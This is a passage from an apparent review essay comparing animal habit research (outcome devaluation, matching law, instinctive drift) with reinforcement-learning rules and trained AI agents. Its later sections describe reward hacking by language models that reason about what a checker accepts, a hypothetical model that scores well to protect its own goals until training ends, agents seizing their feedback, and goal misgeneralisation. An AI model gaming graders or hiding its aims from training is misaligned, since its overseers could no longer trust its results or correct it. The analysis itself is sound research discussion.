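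The rule for delivering rewards also affects whether animals respond to devaluation. A ratio schedule requires a certain number of presses for each reward. On an interval schedule, only the first press after a certain time earns a reward. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) gave rats two sessions of 30 rewards each on one schedule or the other. Ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation and interval-trained rats did not, even when the experimenters matched the groups for the chance that a press earned a reward or for the time between rewards. This probably explains Adams's 1980 result, which came from an interval schedule.

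### Pressing for food the rat rejects

After the unrewarded test, Adams let the rats earn pellets again. All the rats with an aversion now pressed less than controls, including those that had earned 500 rewards in training. These overtrained rats had therefore learned to dislike the pellets, even though they had pressed at the normal rate during the unrewarded test.

Long training might have erased what these rats knew about the lever, or they might have kept the knowledge without using it. The rewarded test can't distinguish these possibilities, because a disgusting pellet would discourage pressing in either case. Experiments on the brain give better evidence. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the rat's brain, before training, and the rats stayed sensitive to the food's value even after extended training. The same researchers also inactivated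 the region in rats that had already been trained extensively, and this restored goal-directed control. A rat could not use knowledge it had lost, so Nelson infers that the association between pressing and food survives overtraining and that the brain actively suppresses it.

An overtrained rat therefore seems to represent both that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad, but its pressing doesn't reflect both facts together. This evidence concerns what the rat has stored and doesn't show that it thinks of the bad food while pressing. On the usual account of habits, it doesn't think of the food then. If so, it is very different from a language model that considers in its chain of thought whether a step is cheating and then takes it.

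Overtrained rats can also keep pressing a lever when doing so delays another reward. Dickinson, Squire and colleagues (1998) trained rats to press two levers for pellets until they had earned either 120 or 360 rewards on each. The experimenters then added free sugar solution at random times, about every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 rewards per lever cut back on pressing that lever, while those that had earned 360 pressed both at similar rates.

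### Finding out that the food is bad

A rat can also persist because it has not yet discovered that it dislikes the food. Balleine and Dickinson (1991) trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session and made them ill straight afterwards. In a later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again since the illness.

Balleine and colleagues explain this as a two-step process. First, the illness creates a hidden association between the solution and feeling sick. Then, when the rat next drinks the solution, it finds the taste unpleasant, and this experience gives the solution a new value that can guide the rat's actions. They call the second step incentive learning.

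Rescorla (1992, 1994) questioned whether rats must taste a food again after it has made them ill before they will work less for it. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, then fell ill once after eating one of the foods. They did less of whichever action had earned that food, although they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that their own earlier results differed because of how close the action was to the food. Their rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food, and they had always pushed the panel less even without another taste. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel between the lever or chain and the food.

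The 2005 experiments tested this explanation by requiring two actions in a fixed order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After one session with sugar solution, eight rats received the injection immediately and eight received it six hours later. Earlier work had shown that an injection delayed this long does not reduce the solution's value. Both groups had performed each action about six times a minute in that session. In the unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

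In the other experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar solution again while the other half drank water. Tasting it again reduced the first action but not the second. The first action was evidently not a habit, since one more taste changed it. Balleine and colleagues think the second action, the one next to the food, responds directly to cues associated with the food, while the first depends on the value the rat has experienced.

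Incentive learning probably does not explain why Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing. The rats with 100 rewards had the same devaluation treatment and pressed less, so the treatment itself gave them enough experience of the bad food.

### Rats that stay goal-directed

Some studies have not found that long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) trained rats to perform two actions for the same food, one moderately and the other extensively, and a third action for a different food. Devaluing the shared food reduced the moderately and extensively trained actions equally. In their 1988 study, extra training made rats more sensitive to devaluation.

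In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested whether goal-directed control grows stronger with time, and it appeared to do so on two kinds of ratio schedule. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* covers even longer training, with 44 rats that earned alcohol on a ratio schedule. On average, drinking alcohol before the test reduced their pressing for it, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100, but the effect grew with training in some rats and shrank in others.

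Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats trained on an interval schedule were insensitive to the reward's loss of value after 2 days of training, sensitive after 8 and insensitive again after 16. After 2 days, the rats probably had not yet learned enough about what the lever produced, since a strong habit is unlikely to form that quickly and then disappear within a week. If so, the insensitivity had different causes early and late in training.

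Other results support the original finding. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice pressed less for a devalued reward after short training but not after extended training.

Defenders of the habit account explain much of this disagreement with Dickinson's 1985 argument that habits develop when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. On a schedule of one pellet per ten presses, a rat that speeds up from 10 to 40 presses a minute goes from one pellet a minute to four. On an interval schedule that makes a pellet available about once a minute, either speed earns roughly one, so the rat has little evidence that its pressing affects how much it gets. Long training can have the same effect on any schedule, because the rat settles into a steady rate and no longer sees what happens when it presses less. A rat with two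 or more actions to choose from, as in Colwill and Rescorla's experiments, keeps switching between them and so keeps experiencing the correlation.

This explains the early experiments well, but later ones cast doubt on it. Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) tested the idea directly and concluded against it in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. Having two actions doesn't always protect goal-directed control either. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with two levers became insensitive to devaluation when separate signals indicated which lever to press. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats pressed two levers in turn. After extensive training, they were sensitive to devaluation when rewards became available about every 90 seconds, but insensitive when the interval was 15 seconds.

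Overtraining is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for insensitivity. Animals can become insensitive after sixty rewards on an interval schedule, or remain sensitive after a hundred sessions on a ratio schedule. Researchers still lack a rule for predicting the result from the training.

### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the first overtraining effect in humans. People pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Sixteen people with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while fifteen with three days of training kept pressing.

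de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce such an effect, all of which failed. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Responding to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still connected, and the amount of training made no significant difference.

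The second experiment used loud noises instead of shocks and gave three groups of 24 people 4, 48 or 96 training trials per signal. The difference across the three groups fell just short of statistical significance. The 48-trial group did adjust less than the 4-trial group, but the 96-trial group did not, although an effect of repetition should have been largest there. In the third experiment, 43 people pressed keys for coins, repeating some associations 32 times and others 160 times. The last two experiments were separate attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, each with at least 24 people per group. None of these last three experiments found stronger habits after longer training.

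Unlike rats, people can say what they know. Everyone in the shock experiment correctly recalled which signal went with which shock. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that the disconnected side was safe, they gave average ratings of about 85 out of 100. Some still kept pressing the pedal for that side. A few may have done so out of habit, but some had doubts, and someone who isn't quite sure that the shocks have stopped has a good reason to press.

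*Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger test of Tricomi's procedure. Four laboratories collected five data sets from 306 people. Training for three days instead of one made no significant difference in any of the data sets.

Pool and colleagues still defend a version of the habit account. A statistical analysis sorted the participants into 94 who adjusted to the devaluation and 212 who hardly did, with similar proportions after short and long training. They suggest that the task may create habits so quickly that most people already had one after a day, leaving little for the extra training to change. Among 199 people who filled in questionnaires, longer training reduced sensitivity to the devaluation in those with low levels of anxiety and worry. This might explain Tricomi's original result, because those participants were in a brain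 scanner and anxious people tend to avoid scanner studies.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings during the test, and they might have wanted to save them for later. The snack's average rating fell, but it could have done so even if some participants still wanted it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome a loss. Among 107 people, longer training again had no effect, and this time most people adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In Pool's study, too, the devaluation tended to have worked less well for people who seemed to act from habit.

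This evidence favours the simpler explanation. The link with anxiety also did not reappear in the new study, and Gera and colleagues found no effect of training when they repeated Tricomi's experiment inside a scanner.

A more successful defence is that people do form habits but usually override them. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which people learned which key to press for each of four symbols, some with limited practice and others with 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped two of the keys. When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, those with long practice tended to press the old key, and did so more than those with limited practice. With more time, they pressed the right one. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar bias in overtrained people who responded within about half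 a second to a second. The bias had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds.

Two further replies concern the training and the measures. According to *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, laboratory training is too short and too concentrated compared with the weeks or months in which everyday habits form. This is plausible, and Adams's rats did form habits more readily when training was spread over ten days. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made actions feel more automatic to people without making the actions less sensitive to the outcome. But changing the measure does not always help. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used the other standard test of habit, in which responding prevents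 the reward, and did not detect habits.

### Other reasons for persisting

The devaluation test gives much stronger evidence when an animal stops than when it carries on. A rat that presses less for a food it now dislikes has normally registered what the lever produces and what the food is worth, and acted on both. If a rat presses as before, the result is null, which Watson and colleagues regard as weak evidence for a habit. Animal experiments often use few subjects, so they can easily miss a real difference. The rat may also be confused, or may be trying out responses because the food has stopped coming.

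Continuing to seek a reward after it loses its value can be goal-directed. Regular cinema-goers eat stale popcorn in a cinema more readily than other people do, and psychologists often cite this as an example of habit. De Houwer (2019) replies that they may think a visit to the cinema is incomplete without popcorn, in which case eating it still serves a purpose.

Researchers can check for most of these possibilities:

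| Why the action continues | What the animal or person has detected | A useful check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habit | That the outcome is bad, and possibly that the action produces it | Allow more time to respond, or inactivate brain regions that support habits |
| No contact with the outcome since devaluation | Nothing that can yet guide the action | Let the animal taste the food again before the test |
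| The outcome is still attractive | No loss of value, because there was little to detect | Measure each individual's liking for the outcome |
| The action serves another purpose | Possibly everything | Make the action costly |
| The animal never learned what the action produces | At most that the outcome is bad | Test after different amounts of training |

To show that an animal knows its reward has gone bad but doesn't use that knowledge, researchers need evidence of the knowledge besides the trained action. Overtrained rats' response to the returning pellets shows that the rats disliked them, and the infralimbic experiments suggest that such rats still knew where pellets came from. These findings come from different groups of rats, so no single rat has been shown to have both the dislike and the knowledge. The groups also differed in that the rats in the infralimbic experiments had eaten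 their fill and had not been ill.

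## How conditioning differs from optimising a reward

In conditioning, reward changes how likely an agent is to take an action. An agent optimises a reward if it chooses actions for the reward it expects them to bring. The two are hard to tell apart until the reward changes, as with habits and goal-directed actions. How far and how fast the resulting behaviours then diverge depends on what the agent stored while learning.

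### Four learning rules

In the table, $s$ is a situation, $a$ is an action, $r$ is the reward that follows, and $s'$ is the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes a stored number.

| Rule | What the agent stores | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value-free strengthening | A habit strength $H$ for each action | $H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[c_a - H(s,a)]$ |
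| Temporal-difference learning | A predicted reward $Q$ for each action | $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)]$ |
| Policy gradient | Network weights $\theta$ | $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ |
| Model-based planning | What each action leads to ($T$) and what that is worth ($R$) | $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ |

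*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) goes further than Thorndike's law of effect by removing reward from the habit rule. In its rule, $c_a$ is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action, so an action gets stronger each time the animal takes it, whatever the outcome. Reward still affects habits indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system favours actions that earn more reward, and repetition turns them into habits.

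Temporal-difference learning stores a prediction. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent got plus what it now expects to get later, minus what it had predicted. Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, treat this kind of rule as the modern form of the law of effect. The agent keeps a table of numbers and looks up the best one. This is quick, but the table doesn't record what the reward was, so a value of 1 could have come from pellets or from sugar solution.

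In a policy gradient, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives action $a$ in state $s$, and its gradient is the direction to change the weights to make $a$ more likely. The reward minus a baseline $b$ determines how far to move the weights, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline is usually an average of rewards, such as the mean score of the sixteen answers to the same question in DeepSeek's procedure.

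A planner stores facts about the world and calculates values when it needs them. If one fact changes, every value that depends on it changes at the next calculation. This takes time and effort, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead the planner looks.

### One devalued pellet under each rule

Suppose a rat can press a lever or leave it alone. In training, every press brings a pellet worth 1. The rat then falls ill after eating pellets, tastes one again and finds it disgusting, so a pellet is now worth −1. In the test, the rat presses ten times and gets no pellets, so each reward is 0. The learning rate is 0.1 throughout.

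Pressing the lever strengthens the habit even when it earns nothing. If the habit strength was 0.8 at the end of training, ten more unrewarded presses raise it to 0.93. It falls only when the rat does something else in front of the lever. Ten trials of grooming would lower it from 0.8 to 0.28.

**Temporal-difference learning.** Each unrewarded press removes a tenth of the stored value, which goes from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, and reaches $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ after ten presses. The value falls identically in a control rat that still likes pellets. The rule therefore predicts that both rats slow down equally and that devaluation makes no difference. Psychologists interpret this pattern as a habit. If the disgusting pellets come back, the value falls faster, dropping from 1 to below zero at the seventh pellet. Adams's overtrained rats also pressed less once their pellets returned.

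Suppose the rat learns by policy gradient and presses with a probability of 90%, but a press now earns a reward of 0 instead of 1. Without a baseline, the update is multiplied by this reward, so the probability doesn't change. With a baseline of 1, each unrewarded press falls below the baseline and makes pressing less likely, but ten in a row lower the probability only to about 89%.

Leaving the lever alone also earns 0, so the same baseline weakens *not* pressing whenever the rat doesn't press. If the rat presses on 90% of trials, each press lowers its preference for pressing by 0.01 and each omission raises it by 0.09, so nine presses and one omission cancel out. A baseline makes learning less noisy but doesn't change its average direction, so pressing declines steadily only if some alternative earns more reward. Similarly, if all sixteen of a language model's answers score 0, they all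 equal the mean, and training strengthens none of them.

**Planning.** The planner has stored that pressing the lever leads to a pellet and that a pellet is now worth −1. It calculates a value of −1 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, so it doesn't press even once. But a planner that had not yet learned the pellet's new value would press as before, like the rats that had not tasted the sugar solution again since their illness.

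The last column of the next table shows what happens if all learning stops after training, before the devaluation.

| Rule | Start of the test | After ten unrewarded presses | If learning had already stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-free strengthening | Strength 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Temporal-difference learning | Value 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | Presses 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
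| Policy gradient, baseline of 1 | Presses 90% of the time | 89% | 90% |
| Planning | Value −1 | Does not press | Value 1, keeps pressing |

An agent whose training has ended never changes by any of these routes. Even the planner keeps pressing, because it still plans with the old value of a pellet. Most deployed language models are in this position, since their weights no longer change. Such a model can still behave differently if its input contains the new information, for instance if a user writes that the tests no longer matter. This change comes from what the model reads and what training taught it to do with such information, not from a reward.

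Switching learning off is also a useful experimental control because it removes the slow decline that complicates tests on live animals. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* uses this control on simulated animals. After training, the simulation fixes all the learned parameters and runs the test with and without devaluation, so any difference must come from what the agent had already stored.

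### Which rules fit animals and people

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain uses both stored values and planning. Stored values are simple to use, while planning is more flexible and makes better use of limited experience. The two compete for control, and the uncertainty of each one's estimates helps determine which one guides behaviour. On this view, a habit is a stored value that has taken over from planning. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe the choice between them as a trade-off between effort and benefit. For example, someone driving home takes the usual route without thinking, and plans a new one only when given a reason, such as a request to stop at a shop.

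A two-step task can distinguish the two systems. A person chooses between two pictures, each of which leads to its own second picture 70% of the time and to the other's second picture otherwise. The second picture may pay out a coin. Suppose a choice leads to the less likely second picture, and it pays out. A learner that only stores values will repeat its first choice, because it was followed by reward. A planner will switch, because the other first picture leads more often to the second picture that paid out. People's choices show a mixture of both patterns, and when Otto and colleagues gave them another task that took up their working memory, the planning almost disappeared.

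Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) connected this task to devaluation in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. Ninety people played for gold and silver coins, paying one cent per choice. The experimenters then announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. People who had planned more during training were better able to stop paying for the worthless coins. How strongly they had relied on stored values made no detectable difference.

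That second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits are stored values, because people who relied more on such values should have formed stronger habits. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that temporal-difference learning should be grouped with planning, since both choose actions by expected reward, and that habits come from repetition alone. In one of their simulations, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon comes to favour B. The habit system keeps favouring A until long after the swap, and changes only once the agent has been choosing B more consistently.

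Experiments in which animals must withhold an action to earn food give another reason to doubt the stored-value account. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018) write in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* that temporal-difference learning handles devaluation well but wrongly predicts that a habit will fade quickly once the action prevents the reward. As possible fixes, they suggest a learning rate that shrinks while conditions stay stable and an added process that strengthens whatever the animal repeats.

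The most direct human test so far supports the idea that repetition strengthens habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied how often people chose an option separately from how much reward it gave, and one of its tasks gave no external reward. Options that people had chosen more often in training produced stronger habits in the later test. But these habits were only weakly related to habits measured by other laboratory tasks, and none of the measures matched what people reported about their everyday habits, so persistent behaviour may not all come from one process.

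The systems can also train one another. In an experiment by Gershman and colleagues, people first learned that button A led to one screen and button B to another. They then chose between the buttons without going on to the later screens, and A gave the larger reward. Next they practised on the later screens alone and found the one behind B gave a far larger reward. When they returned to the two buttons, many shifted towards B. Temporal-difference learning can't produce this shift, because nobody had pressed B and then collected the large reward in a single run. Planning shouldn't either, because the final choices ended at the buttons, where A was still better.

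Gershman and colleagues explain the shift with DYNA, a design from computer science in which an agent uses an internal model of the world to replay past actions, simulate their results and update the stored values as if the experience had been real. In the pellet example, ten such replays would lower the value of pressing from 1 to −0.30 without the animal pressing at all. Distracting people during the practice reduced the shift, as expected if replay takes mental effort. The researchers don't regard their data as decisive, because other combinations of the two systems might produce the same results. If they are right, though, a habit's stored value can fall after its outcome gets worse, even before the animal acts again.

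### The matching law

All four rules can produce behaviour that earns a lot of reward, and many economists and some psychologists have gone further and described animals as maximising it. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found a different regularity in 1961. He gave pigeons two keys to peck, each of which delivered food on its own interval schedule, and the birds divided their pecks in proportion to the food they got from each:

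$$\frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the amounts of food they produce. A bird that gets 40 of its 60 rewards from the left key makes about two thirds of its pecks there.

A bird that follows the matching law may still be maximising. On interval schedules, food can become available at one key while the bird is pecking the other, so the bird gets more food by visiting both, and dividing its visits according to the matching law gets it close to the maximum. To separate the two theories, researchers need a situation where matching and maximising predict different behaviour.

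Herrnstein (1993) discusses melioration, a process that could produce matching but also lead animals to make poor choices. A meliorating animal compares how much each option currently yields for the time spent on it and shifts towards the better one, ignoring how the shift will affect future yields. Suppose $x$ is the share of its recent time a pigeon has spent on the right key. Each minute on the left key yields $4 - 3x$ pellets, and each minute on the right key yields $5 - 3x$.

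| Share of time on the right | Left pays per minute | Right pays per minute | Total per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The right key always gives one more pellet than the left, so a meliorating pigeon keeps shifting to the right until it spends all its time there. All its pecks and all its food then come from the right key, which satisfies the matching law exactly, but it gets half the food it could have had by staying on the left. A temporal-difference learner that stored just one value per key would also end up choosing only the right key. It could avoid this if its description of the situation included its own recent choices and it looked far enough ahead.

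Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, tested this trap on pigeons. In the first condition, every theory predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key, and they did. Vaughan then changed the payoffs so that melioration predicted the birds would move to between 75% and 87.5%, even though they would get less food overall, while maximising predicted they would stay put. The birds moved, and when Bland and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, most of their pigeons also followed the local payoffs.

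Defenders of optimisation have three main replies. One is that animals want leisure as well as food. An interval schedule lets an animal rest while time passes, so a bird that seems to neglect the more productive key may be giving up food for leisure. *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* (1983) describes an experiment that mostly removed this complication. Pecking in one component advanced only that component's schedule, but pecking in the other advanced both. The pigeons favoured the component that advanced both schedules, as maximisation theory predicts.

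Another reply is that pigeons maximise over a very short period. In *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, Silberberg and Ziriax (1985) found that results from a modified version of the procedure fit a bird choosing whatever is best at each moment, but did not fit melioration. Critics answered in 1987 that the theory was too vague for anyone but its developers to test. Even if the theory is correct, it shows only that pigeons optimise short-sightedly, and Vaughan's birds still lost food by doing so.

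A remaining reply is that natural selection did the optimising. A rule such as "move to whatever pays better now" may work very well in fields where seed yields are not arranged to penalise birds that follow it. This is plausible, but it explains how the pigeon was shaped and is little evidence of what the pigeon is trying to do. Rescuing the theory by adding leisure, effort or instinct to what the animal values is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some combination of wants and biases will fit any behaviour, so the claim that an animal maximises has content only if researchers specify its wants in advance.

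### Animals that delay or cancel their own food

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, shops, fairs and television, and by 1961 had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) they describe animals that learned a task for food and then gradually stopped doing it properly.

A raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin. When it had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and held it for several seconds before letting go. With two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them into the box, sometimes for minutes. This behaviour earned no reward and got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

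Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They were quick at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along the ground with its snout and tossing them in the air. In the end a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet, and did not earn enough food for the day. Making the pig hungrier did not help.

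The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because each species slid towards the way it handles food in nature. Pigs root for food, and a raccoon's rubbing and washing may serve to strip the shell off a crayfish. None of the four learning rules predicts the drift on its own. Temporal-difference learning and policy gradients should weaken a detour that delays food, and a planner would never start one. Value-free strengthening could keep the rooting going once it was frequent, but can't explain why a well-trained pig took it up. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) offer a better framework, comparing the law of effect to natural selection. Reward can only select among behaviours that something else has produced, and an animal's evolved responses to food keep producing more of them.

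In 1969, David and Harriet Williams reported a starker case. They lit a key briefly before giving a pigeon grain. Pigeons soon peck such a key, although the grain comes whether or not they peck. The Williamses then arranged for any peck to cancel the grain, and the birds went on pecking and lost much of their food. Other researchers have since found similar behaviour in rats, rabbits, quail and dogs. A common explanation is that food still follows the light on trials when the bird doesn't peck, and this pairing is enough to keep the bird pecking.

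In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams found that pigeons were sensitive to whether pecking cancelled their food, but still pecked when it did. They compared two kinds of trial in the same birds, keeping the amount of food equal. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key made no difference. A companion study, *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972), suggests an explanation. Differences in reward affected longer pecks but not brief ones, which seem to belong to the pigeon's normal way of feeding. Part of the bird's behaviour could therefore reflect the loss of food while another part continued regardless.

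### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In the formulas, a planner uses its estimate of reward, $R$, to choose an action, whereas a policy gradient uses $r$ only in the training step. Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, discusses what this difference could mean for trained AI systems.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would rather receive the reward and go without the pizza. Turner expects that policy-gradient training will not usually produce such agents. The argument runs roughly as follows:

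1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, these computations are about things in the task, such as rubbish and bins, because the agent has no idea of reward that could guide its actions.
3. Training therefore builds up a tendency to pursue those things.
4. If the agent later becomes able to think about reward, it already has other aims, and by those aims reward for its own sake may have little appeal.

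Turner also concludes that a reward doesn't have to describe how good an outcome is. Animal trainers often rely on this. The Brelands, for example, began by rewarding a pig for bringing one coin a short distance, which was useful only as a step towards the next stage of behaviour. Ranking outcomes correctly might therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for a reward to train the intended behaviour.

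Evidence from rats and pigeons supports part of this, since it shows that animals can keep performing rewarded actions without aiming at the reward. Goal-directed rats are also consistent with it, because a rat that works for pellets is pursuing something in the world, as Turner's robot pursues tidy rooms, and not the signal that changes its brain. Many neuroscientists identify that signal with bursts of activity in dopamine neurons. A rat would be a reward optimiser in Turner's sense if it sought that signal and didn't care about food.

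The argument is weakest where it infers what training produces from how training works. Suppose one policy finishes tasks because it aims to finish them, and another because it aims at high scores. If they behave identically in training, they get identical rewards, and the policy gradient favours neither. The mechanics of training show that reward need not become the agent's goal, but whether it does depends on which computations are available for training to strengthen.

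### Planners and models that know about their training

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The planner in the table is the clearest example because it ranks actions by predicted reward. If it learned that pressing its own reward button would produce a high reward, it would press the button. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's idealised agent, which takes control of its feedback, plans this way.

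Planners of this kind fall outside Turner's argument, which covers only model-free policy gradients. Even a planner pursues only its own estimate of reward, so if the designers correct the reward after training stops, the planner keeps maximising the old one. The two kinds of agent can also overlap, because a network trained by policy gradient could learn to plan internally. Its plans might aim at tidy rooms or at reward, and the training formula doesn't determine which.

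Whether an agent keeps learning also matters. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes agents whose training ends from continual learners such as people. Once training ends, reward no longer changes the agent, which simply acts on what it has learned. A continual learner has a practical reason to care about reward, because it changes as it acts, and what it is rewarded for today affects what it will want tomorrow.

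Turner's second step is convincing for the CoastRunners boat, but the objection most relevant to current language models is that they have read about graders and cheating before their reinforcement training begins. Suppose a model working on a coding task reasons about what the checker will accept, and its answer passes. By Turner's own account, training strengthens the reasoning that led to the reward, which here includes the thought about the checker. Training has many chances to strengthen such thoughts because they are useful on almost any graded task, whereas knowledge of a particular task helps only on that task.

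A model could also aim for high reward without valuing it. If it had goals of its own and knew that training alters models that score badly, it might score well to keep those goals intact. It would behave just like a reward optimiser until it believed training was over.

Turner has replied that reward hacking is different from seeking reward for its own sake, because a model that writes the expected outputs into its code has found an unintended solution. This distinction is sound but narrower than the one in the 2022 essay, where an agent could count as a reward optimiser without representing reward at all. By that test, a model that reliably chose passing the checker over doing the work would be a reward optimiser, whatever its reasons.

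A model may earn the same reward whether it aims to do the task, get a high score or protect its aims, so reward totals can't be used to distinguish these possibilities. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly, as it does in some models.

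## Behavioural tests of agents whose goal changes

After training an agent, an experimenter can move the object it learned to reach, give it a different instruction, break a tool it relied on, or make the outcome it worked for worthless, as in outcome devaluation experiments with rats. Researchers have mostly tried the first three changes on artificial agents, and a failure to adapt means something different in each case.

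### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

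Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from reward misspecification, because the CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward that expressed exactly what its designers wanted.

A later replication, *CoinRun*, shows that the coin had little influence on the trained agent's behaviour. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may only be due to its skill at staying alive.

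A little variety in training largely fixes the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

Agents can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. *A Behavioural and Representational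 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a milder version in a language agent, which reliably solved grid puzzles but was influenced by goal-like objects that had no function. This influence probably comes from text about games, where keys usually mean progress.

The CoinRun agent's policy and value estimate had learned different things. The policy chose actions, while the value estimate predicted future reward and helped to adjust the policy during training. The value estimate was highest at the end wall, and a visible coin did not change it significantly. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable, and the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. If the policy had been aiming for the place with the highest estimated value, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

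The value estimate does not choose actions once training is over, so this result does not show that the agent knew it had passed the best place and carried on regardless. The estimate was also wrong, since the wall was worth nothing without the coin. Neither of the network's outputs reflected what the designers wanted. It had no memory of earlier frames, and the coin had always been at the right-hand side of the level during training. The network had no experience comparable to that of a rat in a devaluation experiment, which has been ill after eating the food.

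### Better agents with worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each one and also measured a "true" reward that the agents never received.

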